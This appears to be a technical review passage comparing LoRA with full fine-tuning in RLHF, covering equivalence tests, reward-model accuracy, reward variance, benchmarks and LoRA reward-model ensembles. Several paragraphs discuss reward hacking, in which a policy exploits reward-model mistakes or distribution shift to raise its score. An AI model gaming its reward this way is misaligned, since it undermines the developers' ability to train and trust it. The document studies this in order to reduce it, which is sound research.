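A study can find "no significant difference" between two methods because it is too small to detect one. An ordinary significance test assumes that the methods are equal and checks whether the data contradict that assumption, and the data from a small enough study never will. If one policy wins on seven prompts out of ten and another on four out of ten, the difference of 30 percentage points is not significant, but this does not show that the policies are equally good.

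An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The researchers decide in advance on a margin Δ, the largest difference they would be willing to ignore. They start from the assumption that the true difference is at least that large, and claim equivalence only if the data contradict it in both directions. The standard version runs two one-sided tests at the 5% level, and both succeed when

−Δ < d − 1.645 · SE and d + 1.645 · SE < Δ

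where d is the observed difference. In other words, the 90% confidence interval has to lie entirely within the margin. With 500 prompts per method, the 90% interval for helpfulness runs from −6.7 to +3.3 points. A test with a margin of 2 points would be inconclusive, and so would one with a margin of 5.

The number of prompts needed for an 80% chance of establishing equivalence, if the two methods really are equal, is approximately

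n = (1.645 + 1.28)² · 2p(1 − p) / Δ²

For a win rate of 62% and a margin of 2 points, the required sample size is 8.56 × 0.471 / 0.0004, or about 10,000 prompts per method. The same margin would require about 8,200 prompts on chat messages, 4,900 on Reddit posts and 1,100 on harmlessness. The chat-message test set is clearly too small. The Stanford test set has enough pairs, although several can come from the same question.

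Using the same prompts for both methods usually reduces the number needed, because prompts that are easy for one policy are often easy for the other. The number then depends on how often only one of the two policies wins. If that happens on 20% of helpfulness prompts, about 4,300 prompts would be enough. But the number rises steeply if the methods aren't quite equal. With separate prompts, a true deficit of one point would raise it to about 29,000 per method, and a deficit of 1.7 points would raise it to more than 300,000, because the test would have to distinguish 1.7 from 2.

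The right margin depends on the task. Losing two points of helpfulness win rate might be acceptable in exchange for halving the memory needed to train a reward model. A two-point drop from a harmless rate of 96.6% would raise the share of harmful responses from 3.4% to 5.4%, an increase of more than half, which many developers would reject. A developer who wants to switch to LoRA may not mind if it turns out better, and can then test only whether it is no worse than full RLHF by more than the margin.

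Google's harmlessness scores show that the result of such a test can depend on the rank chosen beforehand. With 500 prompts per method and a margin of 2 points, the rank-1 policy would pass, since the lower end of its 90% interval is −0.1. The rank-16 policy would narrowly fail, at −2.1.

Passing an equivalence test also means little if the judge is poor. A judge that chose at random would give every policy a win rate of about 50%, so with enough prompts any two policies would pass. Researchers therefore need to show that their test detects a known difference, such as that between the SFT model and either trained policy, or between a policy halfway through training and its final version.

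### A comparison with a margin fixed in advance

*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* comes closest to applying these standards to LoRA and full training, though it tests classifiers instead of RLHF policies. Its researchers trained a 400-million-parameter classifier 15 times with each method, changing only the random seed. Before any of the runs, they set a margin of 2 percentage points in balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on safe prompts and the accuracy on unsafe ones.

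The main test used learning rates from earlier work, with LoRA's ten times as high as full training's. Full training scored 84.6% and LoRA 82.6%, a difference of 2.06 points (90% interval 1.17 to 2.95). Full training was evidently better, but the interval included the margin the researchers had set in advance, so they could not say whether the gap was small enough to ignore. If they had chosen the margin after seeing the result, they could have claimed equivalence by choosing 3 points or a real difference by choosing 1.

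They then tried six learning rates for each method, with five seeds at each, and chose the best on separate validation data. Both methods did best at a quarter of their original rate. On the validation data, LoRA had scored 3.4 points lower at its original rate than at its best one, and full training only 0.2 points lower. The researchers repeated the main test at the new rates, again with 15 seeds. LoRA scored 84.4% and full training 84.1%. The interval for LoRA's lead ran from zero to 0.75 points, so the methods were now equivalent even with a margin of 1 point.

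The ratio between the two learning rates was ten both before and after the search, as the usual rule recommends. Both rates had been too high before the search, and this hurt LoRA's results far more than those of full training. A team that follows the rule but starts from a poor rate for full training may therefore still underestimate LoRA. The researchers repeated the test after seeing the first result, and they treat the repeat as an addition to the main test, not a replacement.

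Tuning also made LoRA more predictable. The standard deviation of its accuracy across seeds fell from 2.0 points to 0.65, close to full training's 0.6. If the two methods are equal, a study would need about ten runs of each for an 80% chance of establishing equivalence within 2 points at the original spread, but only three of each at the tuned spread. A proper learning-rate search could therefore offset part of the compute it uses by reducing the number of repeated runs.

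An RLHF version would be harder because comparing policies depends on a judge, whereas the classifiers were scored against human labels. The spread between RLHF runs may also be wider than either of these figures. Training three policies with each method on the Reddit data, at tuned learning rates, would give a first estimate of that spread and of how many more runs an equivalence test would need.

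## Whether LoRA reward models are good enough to train against

The Google group's LoRA and full policies shared a reward model, so we can learn little from their scores about whether LoRA can also train a good reward model. A weak reward model would harm every policy trained against it. The main evidence on the quality of LoRA reward models is the pairwise accuracy of the ones the group trained.

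### Accuracy with full tuning and with LoRA

The figures below for the largest PaLM 2 come from the revised version of the paper by Sidahmed and colleagues, and those for the smallest come from the March version.

| Preference data | Largest model, full tuning | Largest model, LoRA rank 4 | Smallest model, full tuning | Smallest model, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness (Anthropic-HH) | 76.6% | 78.7% | 73.4% | 72.5% (rank 8) |
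| Helpfulness (SHP) | 83.2% | 82.2% | 81.6% | 80.1% (rank 8) |
| Reddit summaries (TL;DR) | 78.7% | 79.7% | 75.4% | 73.2% (rank 4) |

At the largest size, LoRA leads on two datasets and trails on one. At the smallest size it trails on all three.

LoRA's accuracy varied more with rank than it differed from that of full tuning. At the largest model size, full tuning's accuracy falls within LoRA's range across the four ranks on both harmlessness (75.0% to 79.1%) and Reddit summaries (77.0% to 79.7%). The results support the claim that large LoRA reward models are about as accurate as fully tuned ones, but LoRA's two-point lead on harmlessness is weak evidence that it is better.

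In *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, by contrast, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that an open model, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, performed poorly as a reward model when they trained it only with LoRA. They attribute this to the underlying model never having learned to predict rewards. But Google's reward models also started from ordinary language models, so this can't be the whole explanation. A poor learning rate is another possible cause.

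### Helpfulness figures that reappear at another size

The LoRA accuracies in the helpfulness row appear under different model sizes in the two versions of the paper. In the March version, Sidahmed and colleagues reported helpfulness reward models for only the smallest and middle sizes. LoRA's accuracy at the middle size was 82.2% at rank 4, 81.6% at rank 8 and 81.3% at rank 16. The revised version gives the same three figures for the largest size. The model sizes did not change between versions, and neither did the full fine-tuning and rank-4 figures for the other two datasets.

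The three accuracies are unlikely to match by coincidence. If each could have landed anywhere in a two-point range, it had 20 possible values to one decimal place, and the chance of all three matching would be one in 8,000. The group may have copied the old figures into the new table under the wrong size, or one of the versions may have mislabelled the models. But the revised appendix lists training settings for the largest size that differ from the March settings for the middle size, which suggests that the group did run new experiments and leaves the match unexplained.

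If the LoRA figures belong to the middle size, rank 4 should be compared with full tuning's 82.0% at that size. LoRA's one-point deficit then becomes a 0.2-point lead, and the group has published no LoRA result to compare with the 83.2%. The possible error is small, but the row isn't enough to tell whether LoRA still matches full tuning on helpfulness as models get larger.

### The combinations that the group compared

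A team can choose LoRA or full training separately for the reward model and the policy, which makes four possible pipelines. The table shows which ones the Google study clearly documents.

| | Policy trained in full | Policy trained with LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward model tuned in full** | Documented for Reddit posts | Documented for Reddit posts |
| **Reward model trained with LoRA** | Not documented | Not clearly documented |

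The Reddit entries are based on the March version. The revised version describes one fixed reward model per dataset but doesn't state how it was trained. The comparison between the two helpfulness policies, for example, is therefore within a single row, but that could be the top or the bottom one.

Someone choosing between LoRA throughout and full training throughout needs to compare the bottom right cell with the top left. Write Q(m, p) for the quality of a policy trained by method p against a reward model trained by method m. The difference between the two pipelines splits into two parts:

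Q(LoRA, LoRA) − Q(full, full) = [ Q(full, LoRA) − Q(full, full) ] + [ Q(LoRA, LoRA) − Q(full, LoRA) ]

The March results on Reddit posts measure the first bracket, the effect of using LoRA for the policy. The second bracket is the effect of then switching to a LoRA reward model, for which the study reports only pairwise accuracy as a substitute. Suppose that using LoRA for the policy lowers the win rate by half a point, and using it for the reward model lowers it by another three points. The all-LoRA pipeline would then be 3.5 points worse, but a comparison with a shared reward model would show a loss of only half a point.

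Sun and colleagues' AlpacaFarm experiment trained both of its policies against a fully tuned reward model, so it doesn't show how a LoRA reward model compares. A limited search up to October 2026 found no study that trained policies against both kinds of reward model and compared the results.

The Google group had already trained both kinds of reward model on the Reddit data, so it needed to train only one more LoRA policy, against the LoRA reward model, to make the missing comparison. A judge model would have to compare the policies, because scores from different reward models aren't comparable.

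Teams that doubt LoRA reward models can often tune the reward model in full instead. Sidahmed and colleagues report that a full reinforcement learning loop needs at least twice the memory of standard fine-tuning. LoRA reduced the loop's memory to about 76% of the full amount, which is still about 1.5 times what standard fine-tuning needs. On these figures, hardware that can run the loop with LoRA can also tune a reward model of the same size in full.

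### Equal accuracy on different pairs

Two reward models with the same accuracy can make different mistakes. On the Reddit data, the fully tuned model was wrong on 21.3% of pairs and the rank-4 LoRA model on 20.3%. They could therefore disagree on anywhere from 1% of pairs, if their errors overlapped as much as possible, to 41.6%, if they were never wrong on the same pair. If one model overrated long summaries and the other overrated summaries that copy phrases from the post, their test accuracy could be equal, but reinforcement learning would push one policy to write longer summaries and the other to copy more.

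People or other models wrote the responses in the test pairs, so none of these accuracies measures how well a reward model ranks a PaLM 2 policy's responses. During training, the policy's responses move even further from those in the data. For this reason, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, concludes that accuracy on held-out comparisons can't guarantee a good policy.

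*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes reward hacking to this shift. The reward model learns from the SFT model's responses, so it becomes less reliable as the policy changes. According to the paper's analysis, standard RLHF may miss the best policy even with unlimited training data. The paper proposes periodically retraining the reward model on the same comparisons, giving more weight to those that best represent the current policy. Policies trained this way kept improving after standard PPO had stalled.

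Repeated retraining makes the resources needed to train a reward model more important, which favours LoRA. If a LoRA policy stays closer to the SFT model, as it did in the experiments by Rottman and colleagues, its responses also stay closer to those the reward model was trained on. A reward model could therefore be good enough for training a policy with LoRA but not for full training.

### How far apart the scores are

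Pairwise accuracy ignores the size of the difference between two scores, but reinforcement learning depends on it. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study this through the reward variance, which measures how widely a reward model spreads its scores over the responses that a policy is likely to write. They prove that the time t needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount satisfies

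t ≥ c · V^(−1/3)

V is the starting policy's reward variance, averaged over prompts, and c depends on the size of the improvement, the KL penalty, the maximum response length and the policy's architecture. The bound applies to both the reward model's score and the true reward, meaning what people want.

For example, one reward model might score three equally likely summaries from the policy at 0.4, 1.2 and 2.0, while another scores them at 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3. Both rank the summaries in the same order, so they are equally accurate. The variances of their scores are 0.427 and 0.0067, a ratio of 64. The minimum training time scales with the inverse cube root of the variance, so it is four times as long with the second model.

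If the second model had compressed all its scores equally, multiplying them by eight would fix the problem. Rescaling helps much less if the model widely separates garbled from sensible text but gives nearly the same score to every summary the SFT model is likely to write. Even uniform compression matters if left uncorrected, because it gives the KL penalty more relative weight. Halving every reward while β stays at 0.05 has the same effect on the best policy as keeping the rewards and doubling β to 0.1.

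To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with a policy gradient method similar to REINFORCE. A high-quality public reward model stood in for human preferences and supplied the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of two kinds of response pairs: pairs that the starting policy had written, and pairs from a public dataset, UltraFeedback. They also built a reward model that ranked every pair correctly but gave all responses similar scores. These are four of the six, after the researchers had put all the scores on a common scale:

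| Reward model | Accuracy on UltraFeedback pairs | Accuracy on the policy's own pairs | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's pairs | 63.0% | 66.0% | 0.630 |
| Trained on half of each | 75.8% | 64.0% | 0.555 |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback pairs | 76.2% | 58.7% | 0.314 |
| Perfect ranking, similar scores | 100% | 100% | 0.111 |

Training against the perfectly accurate reward model raised the true reward much more slowly than training against less accurate ones. Across the six reward models, the policy's gain in true reward after one pass through the prompts had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94.

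The negative correlation partly reflects the artificial model, and Razin and colleagues say accuracy isn't always a bad sign. With longer training, policies trained with inaccurate reward models stopped improving sooner, and reward hacking could make them worse.

The first and third rows are the most relevant to Google's figures. The model trained only on UltraFeedback pairs was 13 points more accurate on UltraFeedback than the one trained on the policy's pairs, but 7 points less accurate on the policy's own responses. Reward models like this one, accurate on the dataset but not on the policy's responses, worked poorly for training and tended to cause reward hacking. Google measured accuracy only on responses from people and other models, so its figures could hide a similar difference between LoRA and full tuning.

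A team could check for such a difference without collecting many new labels. It would sample several responses to each prompt from the SFT model, score them with both reward models, compare how widely each model's scores vary, and count the pairs of responses that the two models rank differently. People would need to label only those pairs, because the others can't affect which reward model is more accurate.

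### Benchmarks and the policies they predict

Other recent work also finds that accuracy is an unreliable guide to the final policy. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested over 100 reward models on 1,865 prompts covering six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. In most areas, the reward model must score the one good response above three others, so guessing would achieve 25%. Benchmark scores closely tracked performance in best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N responses and the reward model picks one. They were a helpful but weaker guide to performance with PPO.

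Razin and colleagues give a reason for the difference. Best-of-N only needs the reward model to score the best response highest, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it. Reinforcement learning also needs the scores to be spread far enough apart.

The best reward model also depends on the policy. Malik and colleagues found that PPO results could be considerably worse when the reward model and the policy came from different model families or lineages. Google used PaLM 2 for both, so its LoRA and fully tuned reward models should both avoid this problem. When Razin and colleagues trained several policies against four public reward models, the most effective reward model varied by policy, even though the four models' scores on an earlier version of the benchmark ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. If gaps that large don't reliably predict the best reward model, a gap of one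 or two points between LoRA and full tuning is a poor guide to which will produce the better policy.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) attributes part of the problem to accuracy counting every mistake equally. Some mistakes do no harm in reinforcement learning, and some even help. For instance, wrongly ranking two summaries the policy would almost never write has little effect on training. The researchers developed versions of accuracy that account for how harmful each mistake is. On Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, these usually predicted the final policy's performance better than ordinary accuracy did, though the correlation could still be weak.

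The correlations between benchmark rankings and PPO results are also low for reward models that predict individual users' preferences. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the rank correlation was 0.37 for the paper's own benchmark, and 0.03 and 0.14 for two alternatives.

### Several reward models for little more than the memory of one

LoRA makes it practical to use several reward models at once, which may help more than a small gain in the accuracy of one. If the members of an ensemble make different mistakes, a response that exploits one member's mistake will get ordinary scores from the others. Suppose three members score the garbled gymnastics summary 2.6, 1.0 and 0.6, and a sensible summary 2.0, 1.9 and 2.1. A policy trained on the first member alone would learn to prefer the garbled summary, but the average score favours the sensible one, 2.0 to 1.4.

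Zhang and colleagues compared three designs. M is the number of parameters in the backbone, L the number in the output layer that produces the score, A the number in one adapter, and k the number of members:

- separate reward models: k(M + L)
- one backbone with k output layers: M + kL
- one backbone with k output layers and k adapters: M + kL + kA

Three separate reward models, each with a backbone of 7 billion parameters, hold about 21 billion parameters in total. The LoRA ensemble shares one backbone, so with three adapters of 16.7 million parameters, the size that Sun and colleagues used for their policy, it holds about 7.05 billion. At two bytes per parameter, it takes up about 14 gigabytes instead of 42. It saves little computation, however, because each adapter changes what happens inside the backbone, so every response has to pass through the backbone three times. The design without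 adapters needs only one pass, but its members are more alike.

Since training with LoRA alone had worked poorly, Zhang and colleagues first trained the whole backbone, with three output layers, on one set of preferences. They then trained the adapters and output layers on a second, human-labelled set. The ensemble therefore fits neither row of the two-by-two table, and its results can't show that LoRA can replace full tuning. The first stage also needs as much memory as full tuning, so the method saves memory only when adding ensemble members afterwards.

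On the AlpacaFarm instructions, the ensembles consistently improved the win rate over a single reward model, with both best-of-N sampling and PPO. In best-of-N sampling, the LoRA ensemble and the three separate reward models did best. With PPO, the LoRA ensemble did best, but the comparison left out three separate reward models because they needed too much memory. Each PPO result is an average over five runs, more than in most of the RLHF comparisons described earlier.

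On MT-Bench, which tests two-turn conversations, the policy trained with the LoRA ensemble averaged 4.35 (± 0.12), and the policy trained with the shared backbone and no adapters averaged 4.20 (± 0.10). The gap is about as large as its uncertainty. The results table also lists 4.16 for an ensemble of separate models, although the paper says the group could not run one with PPO. That row may be a mislabelled result for a single reward model.

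Zhang and colleagues also tried a more cautious way of combining the scores, which subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

score = mean(r₁, …, r_k) − b · sd(r₁, …, r_k)

Here sd is the standard deviation and b sets the size of the penalty. With b at 1, the garbled summary's score falls from 1.4 to about 0.5, while the sensible one's stays at about 1.9. But in the experiments, subtracting the penalty did no better than using the mean alone. One possible reason is that members trained on the same preferences share many mistakes, and the penalty is small when they all make the same one.

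Razin and colleagues suggest that ensembles have a second benefit, since adding members makes the combined reward less likely to be nearly constant. But averaging can also reduce the variance. If three members each have a variance of 0.4 and their scores are uncorrelated, the variance of the average is only 0.13. An ensemble helps most when one member gives nearly equal scores to everything and the others don't.

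The Google group proposed averaging the weights of several LoRA reward models, which would leave only one model to run. The average should be of the products BA, not of the matrices B and A separately. For example, if B and A are single numbers, 1 and 3 in one adapter and 3 and 1 in another, both products are 3, so their average is 3. Averaging B and A separately gives 2 × 2 = 4, which neither adapter learned.
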